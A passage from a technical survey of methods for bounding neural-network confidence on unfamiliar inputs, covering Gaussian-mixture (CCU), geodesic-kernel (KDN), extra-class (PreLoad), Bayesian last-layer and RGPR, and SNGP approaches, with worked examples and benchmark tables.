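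Each density is a mixture of 100 Gaussians. The network and the Gaussians are trained together by maximising the likelihood of the task images with their labels and of the outliers, which come from 80 Million Tiny Images. The objective would be the same as that of outlier exposure if it used the network's own prediction instead of the mixed one and dropped the density terms. Mixing changes what the network learns, because where the Gaussians give an outlier a very small $r$, the output is nearly uniform whatever the network predicts, so the loss does little to lower the network's own confidence there.

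The Gaussians also need a suitable measure of distance. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 5.5. Changing the values in an 8 × 8 patch by 0.3 moves it only 4.2, even if the patch contained the animal's head. Meinke and Hein therefore rescale each direction of change by how much the task images vary in it:

$$d(x,y) = \bigl\|C^{-1/2}(x-y)\bigr\|_2$$

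Here $C$ is the covariance matrix of the task images. Photographs differ a lot in overall brightness and very little in fine speckle, so a change in brightness counts for less than added speckle. A lower limit on the variances keeps any direction from counting more than 1,000 times as much as another.

### Why the outlier Gaussians must be wider

Take a single task Gaussian of width 1 and a single outlier Gaussian of width 2 with the same centre, in one dimension. At distance $t$ from the centre, the ratio of the densities is

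$$r = 2\,e^{-0.375\,t^2}$$

The narrow Gaussian is higher at the centre but falls faster than the wider one, so the ratio of the narrow density to the wide density tends to zero with distance. The table assumes ten classes, $\lambda=1$ and a network confidence of 0.99 at every distance.

| Distance from the centre | Ratio $r$ | Confidence of the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
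| 3 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

If the widths were exchanged, the ratio at a distance of 5 would be about 5,900, and the mixture would return the network's own confidence. In the far limit, the classifier would be as overconfident as an unmodified ReLU network. The Gaussians initially fitted to the outlier images were wider than those fitted to the task images, as expected for a more varied collection, but training can change the widths. Meinke and Hein therefore widen any outlier Gaussian that is less than twice as wide as the widest task Gaussian after every training step.

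### A guarantee for the limit and one for whole balls

Even if the network is completely certain, the mixture's confidence is at most

$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1+\frac{K-1}{\lambda}\,r(x)\right)$$

The confidence therefore can't exceed $(1+\epsilon)/K$ once $r(x)$ is below $\epsilon\lambda/(K-1)$. In the example, $\epsilon=0.1$ requires a ratio of at most 0.011, which holds beyond a distance of 3.7, so the confidence there is at most 0.11. If the designer sets $\lambda=0.1$ because outliers are rare, the distance rises to 4.5.

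Meinke and Hein's theorem covers mixtures of many Gaussians with different centres. It applies when every outlier Gaussian is wider than every task Gaussian. The appendix gives this condition on the distance $D$ from the input to the nearest training example $x_i$, where $\Delta=\theta^2/\sigma^2-1$:

$$D \ge d(x_i,\mu) + d(\mu,\nu)\left[\frac{2}{\Delta}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\right] + \frac{\theta}{\sqrt{\Delta}}\sqrt{\log\left(\frac{K-1}{\epsilon\lambda}\cdot\frac{\sum_k\alpha_k}{\beta}\right)}$$

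Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the centre and width of the task Gaussian closest to the input, relative to its width, and $\nu$ and $\theta$ are the centre and width of one outlier Gaussian. The task Gaussians have peak heights $\alpha_k$, and the outlier Gaussian has peak height $\beta$. The middle term grows quickly when the two widths are similar, because a slightly wider Gaussian centred elsewhere takes a long distance to match the height of the narrower one. The theorem in the main text omits $\lambda$, which makes no difference when $\lambda=1$.

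The last term appears to lack a factor of $\sqrt 2$. In the one-dimensional example, the first two terms vanish if there is a training example at the common centre. The condition then gives a distance of 2.6, where the confidence can still be 0.22, but the direct calculation above gives 3.7. This factor doesn't affect the limit, because the prediction becomes uniform as the distance grows for any Gaussians that meet the condition on widths.

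The other guarantee covers every input within a distance $R$ of a chosen point $x_0$. No point in this ball is closer to a task centre than $d(x_0,\mu_k)-R$, which gives an upper limit on the task density. No point is farther from an outlier centre than $d(x_0,\nu_l)+R$, which gives a lower limit on the outlier density. If $b$ is the ratio of these two limits, the confidence anywhere in the ball is at most

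$$\frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{1+Kb/\lambda}{1+b/\lambda}$$

This requires only the distances from $x_0$ to 200 centres, whereas interval bounds must be propagated from the ball through every layer of a network and become looser in the process.

This limit can also be loose. In the one-dimensional example, the guaranteed upper limit on confidence is 0.103 in a ball of radius 1 around the point 6. With a radius of 2, the limit is 0.70, although the true maximum in that ball is only 0.104. The limit is loose because the calculation uses the point 4 to bound the task density and the point 8 to bound the outlier density, and no single input can be at both points.

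### Attacks inside the certified balls

To compare CCU with other methods, Meinke and Hein drew 200 images of uniform noise for each task. Around each image, they computed the largest ball in which CCU's confidence provably stays below 1.1 times the uniform level, or 11% for ten classes. They then searched the same ball for the input on which each method was most confident, using 500 gradient steps and 50 random restarts. They counted this search as a successful attack if the confidence it found exceeded the method's median confidence on the task's own test images.

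Every attack succeeded against normal training, outlier exposure and an ensemble that averages five networks, on all five tasks (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100). Between 0% and 3.5% of attacks succeeded against ACET, whose training searches for attack inputs, and none succeeded against CCU.

CCU's perfect result follows from the choice of balls, so it isn't evidence that CCU would do better than ACET elsewhere. The failure of outlier exposure is more informative. It ranked the CIFAR-10 photographs above uniform noise almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.988, but after the attack its AUROC was 0. None of the balls contained a training or test image, so no real photograph nearby could justify the method's confidence there.

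The next table compares the methods by AUROC on unfamiliar images without an attack. ACET uses Tiny Images as its outliers here, as outlier exposure and CCU do.

| Trained on | Tested on | Normal | ACET | Outlier exposure | CCU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.892 | 0.950 | 0.958 | 0.920 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.873 | 0.869 | 0.953 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.958 | 0.937 | 0.988 | 0.982 |
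| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.968 | 1.000 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.786 | 0.772 | 0.816 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.788 | 0.739 | 0.935 | 0.942 |
| CIFAR-100 | Smoothed noise | 0.734 | 0.629 | 0.869 | 0.946 |

Meinke and Hein compared CCU with outlier exposure on 28 pairs of datasets. Outlier exposure had the higher AUROC on nine, CCU had the higher AUROC on eight, and they tied on eleven. The densities therefore added a guarantee but did not improve average detection. Compared with outlier exposure, CCU improved detection most clearly on noise and did worse on letters and on photographs similar to those in the task.

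Meinke and Hein conclude that CCU causes no loss of accuracy. That is nearly true on CIFAR-10, where the error rate was 5.8%, against 5.6% for normal training. On CIFAR-100, CCU's error rate was 25.9%, the highest of the four methods in the table, against 23.3% for normal training.

### What Gaussians on pixels cannot tell apart

A Gaussian mixture on pixels can recognise static as unfamiliar because static varies in directions where photographs hardly vary. It is much less able to recognise an unfamiliar photograph. A picture of a chimpanzee has the same kinds of smooth regions and edges as a picture of a dog, and the rescaled distance still compares the two images position by position. Moving the dog a few pixels to the left changes many values but not the content. CCU's low confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs therefore probably comes mostly from training the network on outliers, and little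 of it from the Gaussians.

In high dimensions, confidence can change abruptly with distance, a difficulty that doesn't appear in the one-dimensional example. For the same two concentric Gaussians in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, typical samples from the task Gaussian lie about 55 of its widths from the centre, and those from the outlier Gaussian about 111. The densities are equal at about 75.4 widths, and around that distance the probability of belonging to the task drops from 0.99 to 0.01 within less than 0.2 widths. At 74 widths the mixture returns the network's own confidence, and at 77 widths it is practically uniform.

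So in this simplified case confidence drops abruptly, and a small error in the fitted widths could put a whole class of images on the wrong side of the drop. The theorem still holds, because it concerns inputs far beyond that point. But in so many dimensions, the ratio of two densities is little help to a designer who wants confidence to fall gradually around the data.

Meinke and Hein chose Gaussians because their tails are predictable. Variational autoencoders, normalizing flows and generative adversarial networks model images far better than 100 Gaussians do, but Meinke and Hein cite findings that such models can assign high densities to images unlike their training data, and nobody had a direct way to control those densities arbitrarily far from the training data. Hein and colleagues had earlier preferred to change the training for this reason. Meinke and Hein leave combining a powerful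 density model with a guarantee to future work.

### Gaussians on the pieces of a trained network

A trained network provides another way to measure how near two inputs are. Its ReLU units divide the input space into polytopes, and two inputs that activate nearly the same units undergo nearly the same calculation. In *Simple Calibration via Geodesic Kernels*, Dey, Xu and colleagues (2025) use this similarity to adjust a network's confidence after training, without any outliers. They call the method KDN for networks and KDF for random forests. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to an input until it reaches an endpoint called a leaf. Inputs that reach the same leaf in every tree share a region, and KDF uses these regions in place of polytopes.

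KDN first groups the training examples by polytope and discards the empty polytopes. It then fits a Gaussian to the examples in each remaining polytope, with a separate width for each coordinate. A small constant keeps the widths above zero even when a polytope contains only one example.

The method then needs a distance between polytopes. A path is a sequence of units, one from each hidden layer. The similarity of two inputs is the share of paths on which every unit is in the same state, on or off, for both inputs. This equals the product of the layers' shares of matching units. If nine of ten units match in the first layer and eight of ten in the second, the similarity is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The "geodesic" distance is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.28. For a forest, the similarity is the share of trees in which both inputs reach the same leaf.

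For a new input $x$, KDN finds the populated polytope at the smallest geodesic distance and uses only that polytope's Gaussian. Let $G(x)$ be the Gaussian's height at $x$. If the polytope holds $n_r$ of the $n$ training examples, $n_{ry}$ of them from class $y$, and $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the whole training set, the method in its simplest form gives

$$p(y|x) = \frac{G(x)\,n_{ry}/n + c\,P(y)}{G(x)\,n_r/n + c}$$

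The constant $c$ is the same for every input and class. The result is again a mixture, this time of the class shares inside the polytope and the class frequencies of the training set.

Suppose 700 of 1,000 training examples belong to class 1, but only two of the 20 in the nearest polytope do, and $c=0.01$. Where the Gaussian's height is 5, class 1 gets a probability of 0.15, close to its share of 0.1 inside the polytope. Where the height is 0.05, class 1 gets 0.65. Mixing with the class frequencies changes the predicted class here, which mixing with a uniform prediction never does.

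Far from the training data, $G(x)$ tends to zero and the prediction tends to $P(y)$. Without the constant, the height of the Gaussian would cancel, as it does in the ideal classifier for Gaussian noise, and the class shares of the polytope would hold at any distance. The constant is inversely proportional to $\log n$, so its influence shrinks slowly as the training set grows. Going from a thousand examples to a million halves the constant.

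Most polytopes contain very few examples. When Dey and colleagues enlarged a four-layer network trained on 10,000 examples, the number of populated polytopes rose until it levelled off at the number of examples. An example alone in its polytope would give its own class a share of 1. KDN therefore also counts examples from other polytopes, weighted by their similarity raised to a power that grows with the size of the training set. With a power of 10, an example with a similarity of 0.9 has a weight of 0.35, and one with a similarity of 0.5 has a weight of 0.001.

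Dey and colleagues give no distance at which the limit is nearly reached, and argue that no such guarantee can hold for all training distributions. CCU's theorem shows that one can still use the fitted Gaussians to calculate such a distance. This should also be possible for KDN, since its Gaussians have known widths and heights.

### Results on tables and on images

On six synthetic two-class problems, the confidence of KDN and KDF fell towards 0.5 outside the training data. Choosing the nearest polytope by Euclidean distance instead of geodesic distance gave worse results, particularly as the number of dimensions grew.

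They also rescaled 45 tabular datasets from a public benchmark so that the longest training example had length 1, then tested points on spheres of radius 1 to 5. Accuracy stayed close to that of the original networks and forests. On the task's own data, the new probabilities were about as well calibrated as those from isotonic and sigmoid regression, two standard corrections fitted on held-out data. Away from the data, KDN and KDF did far better, because the standard corrections only adjust a confidence that is already wrong there. Random points on a sphere are the easiest kind of unfamiliar input for a method based on distance, so these results give little evidence of how the methods would handle, for instance, patients with a disease missing from the training set.

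For images, Dey and colleagues fit KDN to features from a vision transformer rather than to pixels. They take a transformer pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tune it on the task, and use the features that it passes to its last few fully connected layers. They measure error on unfamiliar images as the average gap between the confidence and the largest class frequency. When the $K$ classes are equally common, this error is the mean confidence minus $1/K$, so the table gives mean confidences calculated by adding $1/K$ to the error.

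| Trained on | Tested on | Network alone | Outlier exposure | KDN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.97 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | Uniform noise | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

KDN's predictions were close to uniform on house numbers, and it more than halved the confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, where pixel densities had contributed little. It needed no outliers, but accuracy fell by 0.6 to 1.3 percentage points. On CIFAR-100, KDN also lowered the ECE from 0.10 to 0.02, so its low confidence on strange images didn't come from low confidence on everything.

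Much of this success may be due to the transformer. ImageNet contains many of the objects in CIFAR-100, so the transformer's features had already been trained on objects from the "unfamiliar" classes, even though the classifier had not. A smaller experiment avoids this problem, although its images are very simple. The researchers trained a small convolutional network from scratch to distinguish circles from rectangles, then tested it on circles of a different brightness, blends of the two shapes, and ellipses. KDN's confidence fell as the images became less like the training set, while the network alone stayed overconfident.

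Fitting KDN to features also changes what it guarantees. The prediction tends to the class frequencies when the *features* move far from those of the training images, so an unfamiliar image whose features land among the training features still gets a confident prediction. Vision transformers normally apply a layer norm to their final features, which keeps them within a bounded region, so no image may reach the limit in the proof.

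The current implementation of KDN also requires too much computation for datasets of ImageNet's size, as Dey and colleagues acknowledge. It compares every pair of training examples, which means about 2.5 billion comparisons for 50,000 images. Once the network was trained, however, fitting KDN took a few minutes on a laptop's processor, while ACET took about two days on graphics processors.

### An extra class that takes over

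Rashid and colleagues object to CCU for a different reason. Modelling the density of the inputs is harder than classifying them, so they think a classifier shouldn't depend on a density model. Their method, PreLoad, instead adds a class for inputs that belong to none of the others. The logit for this class is based on squared features, as described in the section on ReLU networks.

Rashid and colleagues trace the idea of an extra class back to a 2017 method that trained such a class on unlabelled data to make a classifier more accurate, and to a later method that trained it on outliers. In these methods the extra logit has the same form as the others. This does not guarantee low confidence far away, because the extra class only adds one row to the matrix $V$ of each polytope. Along almost every ray, the probability of some class still tends to one, and nothing ensures that it is the extra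 class.

With squared features, no original class's probability can approach 1 along any ray, whatever the architecture. For that to happen, the class's logit would have to exceed the extra logit by an unbounded amount. The extra logit can't fall below its constant, because its weights are positive and squares can't be negative, so the features would have to grow without bound. Their squares would then grow faster, and the extra logit would overtake the original one. Any higher even power would also work.

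Far from the training data, the original classes together get very little probability, but the ratios between their probabilities can be as extreme as before. In the earlier example at $x=20$, the logits are 20 and 0 for the two classes and 35 for the extra one. The first class has a probability of about 0.0000003, but this is still almost half a billion times the probability of the second. Rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1 would restore the original overconfidence.

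Dividing the extra class's probability $p_{K+1}$ equally among the others gives a class posterior that fades to uniform. This is the mixture from the opening section, with $w(x)=1-p_{K+1}(x)$. CCU calculates this weight from two densities, and PreLoad learns it as part of the classifier. In the example, the resulting confidence is 0.997 at $x=10$, 0.75 at about $x=13.7$, where the extra class is as probable as the top original class, and 0.5 at $x=20$.

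The theorem doesn't determine where the extra class becomes the most probable. If the training data lie between −3 and 3 and this happens only at 13.7, predictions remain confident over a wide region outside the data. Changing the extra logit from $0.1x^2-5$ to $0.5x^2-5$ would move the point to 4.3, with little effect on predictions for the training data. PreLoad learns the logit's coefficients from its outlier images, either by training the network from the start or by fine-tuning a trained one.

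For natural images, the squares may even make the extra logit smaller on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. Kang and colleagues found that a network's features tend to shrink on unfamiliar inputs, and small features give a small extra logit. In the example, features of zero give the extra class a probability of 0.3%, and the other two classes share the rest equally. Confidence would then be low, but PreLoad would miss the input because it flags only inputs for which the extra class is the most probable. Training on outliers has to counteract the shrinking, for example by making the features large on unrelated images, and the proof does not guarantee that this also works on images unlike those outliers.

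## Gaussian uncertainty in the weights and the last layer

The classifiers described so far mostly rely on a single set of weights. Training rarely determines this set completely, because many sets of weights fit the training data about equally well but give different predictions on other inputs. A Bayesian neural network therefore uses a probability distribution over its weights, the weight distribution, and averages the class probabilities over it. Where plausible weights give different predictions, the average is less confident than most of the individual predictions.

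*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) proves that a Gaussian distribution over the weights keeps the confidence of a two-class ReLU network below some limit less than 1, however far the input is from the training data. That limit can still be very high.

### Averaging over an uncertain logit

With two classes, a network needs only one logit $a$, the log-odds of class 1. The probability of class 1 is

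$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

If the weights are uncertain, so is the logit. Suppose it follows a Gaussian with mean $m$ and variance $v$. The average probability has no exact formula, but a standard approximation gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{sigmoid}(a)] \approx \mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}\right)$$

The approximation works because the sigmoid nearly equals $\Phi(\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a)$, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$. If $a$ is itself Gaussian and independent of that variable, the difference between the variable and $\sqrt{\pi/8}\,a$ is also Gaussian, with variance $1+\pi v/8$. The square root in the approximation is the standard deviation of this difference.

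A logit of exactly 4 gives a confidence of 0.98. If the logit is instead Gaussian with mean 4, the confidence is 0.86 with a variance of 10 and 0.65 with a variance of 100. Temperature scaling also divides the logit, but it uses the same divisor for every input, while the divisor here depends on the variance of the logit for that input.

The division never changes the sign of $m$, so the predicted class stays the same. With more than two classes, a common extension of the formula divides each logit's mean by a square root that depends on that logit's variance, and the predicted class can then change. For example, if two logits have means of 3 and 2 and variances of 20 and 0, the first mean shrinks to about 1 while the second stays at 2, making the second logit the larger one.

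### A Gaussian for the last layer only

The Laplace approximation derives a Gaussian distribution over the weights from a trained network. Kristiadi and colleagues mostly apply it only to the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed. The logit is then $w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features entering the last layer and $w$ is that layer's weight vector.

The trained weights become the mean $\mu$ of the Gaussian. The next step is to measure how sharply the training loss curves upwards around them. Sharp curvature in some direction means that a small change of the weights would spoil the fit, so the data determine the weights well in that direction. For two classes the curvature is the matrix

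$$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $p_i$ is the predicted probability of class 1 for training example $i$ and $\phi_i$ is its feature vector. Weight decay adds a little curvature in every direction. It corresponds to a prior belief that the weights are Gaussian around zero, with some variance $\sigma_0^2$. Inverting the total curvature gives the covariance of the weights:

$$\Sigma = \left(H + \frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}I\right)^{-1}$$

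For a new input, the logit has mean $\mu\cdot\phi(x)$ and variance $\phi(x)^\top\Sigma\,\phi(x)$, which go into the averaging formula.

The weights keep their whole prior variance in directions where the training features are always zero, so an input with features in those directions has a very uncertain logit. Examples that the network classifies with near certainty add little to $H$ because each example's contribution is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 for a prediction of 0.5 but only about 0.001 for a prediction of 0.999.

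The method can also cover all the weights. The network's output is no longer linear in them, so Kristiadi and colleagues replace it with a linear approximation around the trained weights. A full covariance matrix for millions of weights is too large to store, so practical versions keep only part of it. The diagonal version, for example, treats every weight as independent of the others.

### A limit that may be close to 1

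Along a ray from the origin, the features of a ReLU network eventually grow in proportion to distance. The mean of the logit grows in the same proportion, and so does its standard deviation. Their ratio therefore settles at a constant, and the confidence does too. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that in the far limit the confidence is at most

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sqrt{(\pi/8)\,\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

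where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest variance that the weight distribution has in any direction. They prove a similar bound for a Gaussian over all the weights. Neither proof requires the Gaussian to come from Bayes' rule. Any Gaussian with some variance in every direction will do, although the proofs take the averaging formula as given.

A small example shows how weak the bound can be. Suppose there is one feature, its value is 1 or −1 in each of 100 training examples, and the trained weight is 2.2. Every training prediction then has a confidence of 0.90, and the curvature is 100 × 0.09 = 9. With a prior variance of 1, the weight has a variance of 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1. As the feature grows, the confidence rises to a limit of 0.99998. Raising the prior variance to infinity hardly helps, because the variance of the weight only increases to 0.11. The data determine this weight well, and the Gaussian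 does not include any uncertainty about whether the same rule holds a thousand times farther out.

A large prior variance lowers confidence in directions where the data are sparse, but it also lowers confidence on ordinary task inputs. To balance these effects, Kristiadi and colleagues tune the variance on held-out task images and images of uniform noise, rewarding correct predictions on the task images and uncertain ones on the noise. The method needs no retraining, but tuning the variance does use a simple kind of outlier.

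### What the last-layer Gaussian did in experiments

Kristiadi and colleagues built a two-class problem from each dataset, using the pair of classes that was hardest for a network to distinguish. They then measured mean confidence on the test images and on noise images multiplied by 100, which puts the pixel values far outside the valid range.

| Two classes from | Ordinary network, task | Ordinary network, scaled noise | Last-layer Gaussian, task | Last-layer Gaussian, scaled noise |
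|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.794 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.963 | 0.989 | 0.764 | 0.506 |
| SVHN | 0.994 | 0.988 | 0.807 | 0.512 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.945 | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0.535 |

Confidence on the scaled noise fell close to 0.5 in three of the four problems. Confidence on the task images also fell a lot. Such networks usually recognise nearly all of the MNIST digits, so one with an average confidence of 0.79 on them is probably badly underconfident.

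The theorem covers only two classes, but the researchers ran similar tests on the full datasets, now with noise multiplied by 2,000. The last column below gives results for a Gaussian over all the layers that also keeps some of the correlations between weights.

| Trained on | Tested on | Ordinary network | Last-layer Gaussian | All-layer Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST | 0.992 | 0.984 | 0.929 |
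| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.823 | 0.702 | 0.587 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.556 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.928 | 0.865 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.625 | 0.459 | 0.430 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 0.987 | 0.174 | 0.618 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.535 | 0.427 | 0.414 |
| CIFAR-100 | Scaled noise | 0.995 | 0.059 | 0.371 |

The paper concludes that all the Bayesian methods perform well on the scaled noise, but for MNIST the last-layer Gaussian left the confidence at 0.999, which is consistent with a limit below 1. For CIFAR-10 the same method lowered the confidence to 0.174, further than the all-layer Gaussian did. The limit far from the training data thus depends heavily on the particular network, even though the prior variance was tuned on noise of the same kind.

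On house numbers, the CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence fell by about a quarter, but the AUROC rose only from 0.958 to 0.964. The last-layer Gaussian lowered confidence on most images without changing their ranking much.

The last-layer version also takes little compute. Fitting it to the CIFAR-10 network took 23 seconds, and predicting the test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer Gaussian in the table. It can also be added to a network trained with ACET or outlier exposure, which have no guarantee of their own in the far limit.

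### Variance that grows with the cube of distance

*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* attributes the limit staying above uniform to the growth rate of the variance. Let $t$ be the distance along a ray, and suppose the logit has mean $2t$. The table gives the confidence under three assumptions about the variance.

| Distance $t$ | No variance | Variance $t^2$ | Variance $t^3$ |
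|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 10 | practically 1 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 100 | practically 1 | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| 10,000 | practically 1 | 0.96 | 0.51 |

With a variance of $t^2$, the standard deviation grows at the same rate as the mean, and the confidence levels off near 0.96. With a variance of $t^3$, the standard deviation grows faster than the mean, and the confidence tends to 0.5.

A network with a fixed number of ReLU units can't produce cubic growth. Take a unit on a line that switches on at the point $c$, so that its output at $t$ is $t-c$. If its outgoing weight is uncertain, it contributes a variance proportional to $(t-c)^2$, and any finite sum of such terms is quadratic. Cubic growth requires new units to keep switching on as the input moves outwards. Spreading infinitely many of them evenly along the line, each with a suitably small weight variance, gives a total of

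$$\int_0^t \sigma^2 (t-c)^2\,dc = \frac{\sigma^2 t^3}{3}$$

This formula gives the combined effect of these units, so nobody has to build or train them. The proposed method, ReLU-GP residual (RGPR), adds an independent Gaussian with mean zero and this variance to each logit of a trained Bayesian network. For inputs with many coordinates, it averages the variances across coordinates.

Cubic growth also keeps the added variance small near the data. With $\sigma=1$, it is 0.0003 at $t=0.1$ and 333 at $t=10$. If the training inputs are centred on the origin and scaled to be small, the network's predictions for them hardly change.

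The paper proves that with RGPR every class probability tends to $1/K$ along every ray, for any number of classes. The proof assumes the linear approximation to the network and the averaging formula for several classes. The probabilities approach uniform slowly, because the mean divided by the standard deviation shrinks only as one over the square root of distance. In the table, the probability falls from 0.58 to 0.51 as the distance increases a hundredfold.

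In experiments with scaled-up test images, the last-layer Gaussian alone fell short of a uniform prediction on all four image datasets, most obviously on MNIST. With RGPR, the confidence became uniform at small scaling factors.

Pixel values are bounded, so extra variance in the far limit has little effect on real photographs. The method therefore also applies the same formula to the features inside the network, after subtracting each feature's training average and dividing by its standard deviation. An unfamiliar image can then gain variance by producing unusual features, even if its pixel values are ordinary. A separate strength $\sigma$ for each layer controls how much variance is added.

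The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold that keeps 95% of task images, averaged over five out-distributions. Lower values are better.

| Method | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28.2% | 38.9% | 17.8% | 72.2% |
| Ensemble | 23.0% | 51.0% | 11.3% | 74.7% |
| Last-layer Gaussian | 24.8% | 29.8% | 15.7% | 69.5% |
| With RGPR, tuned on task images | 3.9% | 29.6% | 13.8% | 65.8% |
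| With RGPR, tuned on task and noise images | 3.6% | 24.2% | 9.6% | 63.0% |

RGPR made a large difference on MNIST and a modest one elsewhere. For CIFAR-100, almost two thirds of the unfamiliar images still passed.

Tuning the strengths on noise images improved detection but slightly worsened the calibration on task images. When the researchers tuned them on small ImageNet pictures instead, which are closer to the training data, detection improved further and calibration got worse. They explain that a single strength per layer can't give high variance to an outlier and low variance to a training image that resembles it.

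### When the features lose the difference

Both of these methods use the features of an ordinary trained network unchanged, but an unfamiliar image may have the same features as a training image, which researchers call feature collapse. Training rewards only features that separate the classes. A network that tells trucks from birds might need to detect little more than wheels and wings. A photograph of a tractor could then have almost the same features as a truck, and no output layer could tell the two apart, whatever its variance. Feature collapse causes the feature overlap measured in the section on ReLU networks.

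*Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) introduces the spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) to address this problem. SNGP constrains the hidden layers so that different inputs keep different features, and it replaces the output layer with one whose uncertainty depends on the distance between features. The paper motivates this design with the minimax argument from the opening section, which requires an estimate of how likely an input is to belong to the task.

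The restraint applies to residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input, so that the output is $x+g(x)$. Suppose the corrections for two inputs never differ by more than $\alpha$ times the distance between the inputs, with $\alpha$ below 1. The correction can then cancel only part of that distance, and the block's outputs are at least $1-\alpha$ and at most $1+\alpha$ times as far apart as its inputs. Over $B$ blocks,

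$$(1-\alpha)^{B}\,\|x-x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x)-h(x')\| \;\le\; (1+\alpha)^{B}\,\|x-x'\|$$

where $h$ is the map from inputs to features. The lower limit rules out complete collapse, and the upper limit stops small perturbations from changing the features very much.

Spectral normalisation enforces the condition by limiting the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and, if it exceeds a chosen limit, scales the whole matrix down to meet the limit. For example, if the limit is 1 and a matrix can stretch a vector fourfold, SNGP divides every entry of the matrix by 4.

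The guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With twelve blocks and $\alpha=0.1$, distances can shrink to 0.28 times their original size or grow to 3.1 times it. With $\alpha=0.5$, these factors become 0.0002 and 130, so the lower limit ensures little.

### Turning distance into doubt

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. In the version that SNGP uses, the function's values at two points have a correlation of $e^{-d^2/2}$ before any data are observed, where $d$ is the distance between the points' feature vectors. Training examples therefore determine the function's values at nearby points but have almost no effect on its values at distant ones.

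Suppose the logit is known to be 4 at a single training example and has a prior variance of 1 everywhere else. At distance $d$, the process gives the logit a mean of $4e^{-d^2/2}$ and a variance of $1-e^{-d^2}$:

| Distance in features | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 2.43 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.51 |

Here the mean shrinks toward 0 and the variance levels off at 1, whereas with a Gaussian over ordinary last-layer weights the mean and the standard deviation grow together. The shrinking mean accounts for most of the drop in confidence in this example, since the confidence at distance 3 would be 0.51 even without any variance. The predictions of the RBF networks in the previous section become uniform for the same reason.

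The table also shows why SNGP constrains the hidden layers. If feature collapse puts an unfamiliar image at distance 0 from a training example, the classifier gives the image the same confidence as the example, 0.98.

An exact Gaussian process inverts a matrix with one row per training example, which takes too much computation for large datasets. SNGP approximates the Gaussian process by passing the features through 1,024 cosine functions with random, fixed weights. Only a linear layer on top of the cosines has to be learned, so the Laplace approximation applies as before. SNGP computes the covariance in one pass through the data at the end of training, and each prediction then takes a single pass through the network.

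The researchers prove that the prediction becomes uniform as the features move away from the training data. The proof relies on correlations falling to zero, as they do in the exact process. A finite number of cosines only approximates this, because cosines repeat. In a one-dimensional example from Liu and colleagues, the approximation closely follows the exact process but has small ripples far from the data.

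On two-dimensional problems with two classes, SNGP became uncertain away from the data in every direction. An ensemble of ten ordinary networks and a network with the Gaussian process layer but no spectral normalisation were both uncertain mainly near the boundary between the classes.

### SNGP against ensembles on images

Liu and colleagues (2022) tested SNGP on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with a wide residual network and repeated each experiment ten times. Each ensemble below has ten networks, and the AUROC uses confidence as the score.

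| Trained on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | AUROC, SVHN | AUROC, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 95.8% | 0.028 | 0.153 | 0.946 | 0.893 |
| Spectral normalisation only | 96.0% | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.945 | 0.894 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 95.8% | 0.017 | 0.100 | 0.964 | 0.902 |
| SNGP | 95.7% | 0.017 | 0.099 | 0.960 | 0.902 |
| Ensemble | 96.4% | 0.011 | 0.092 | 0.947 | 0.914 |
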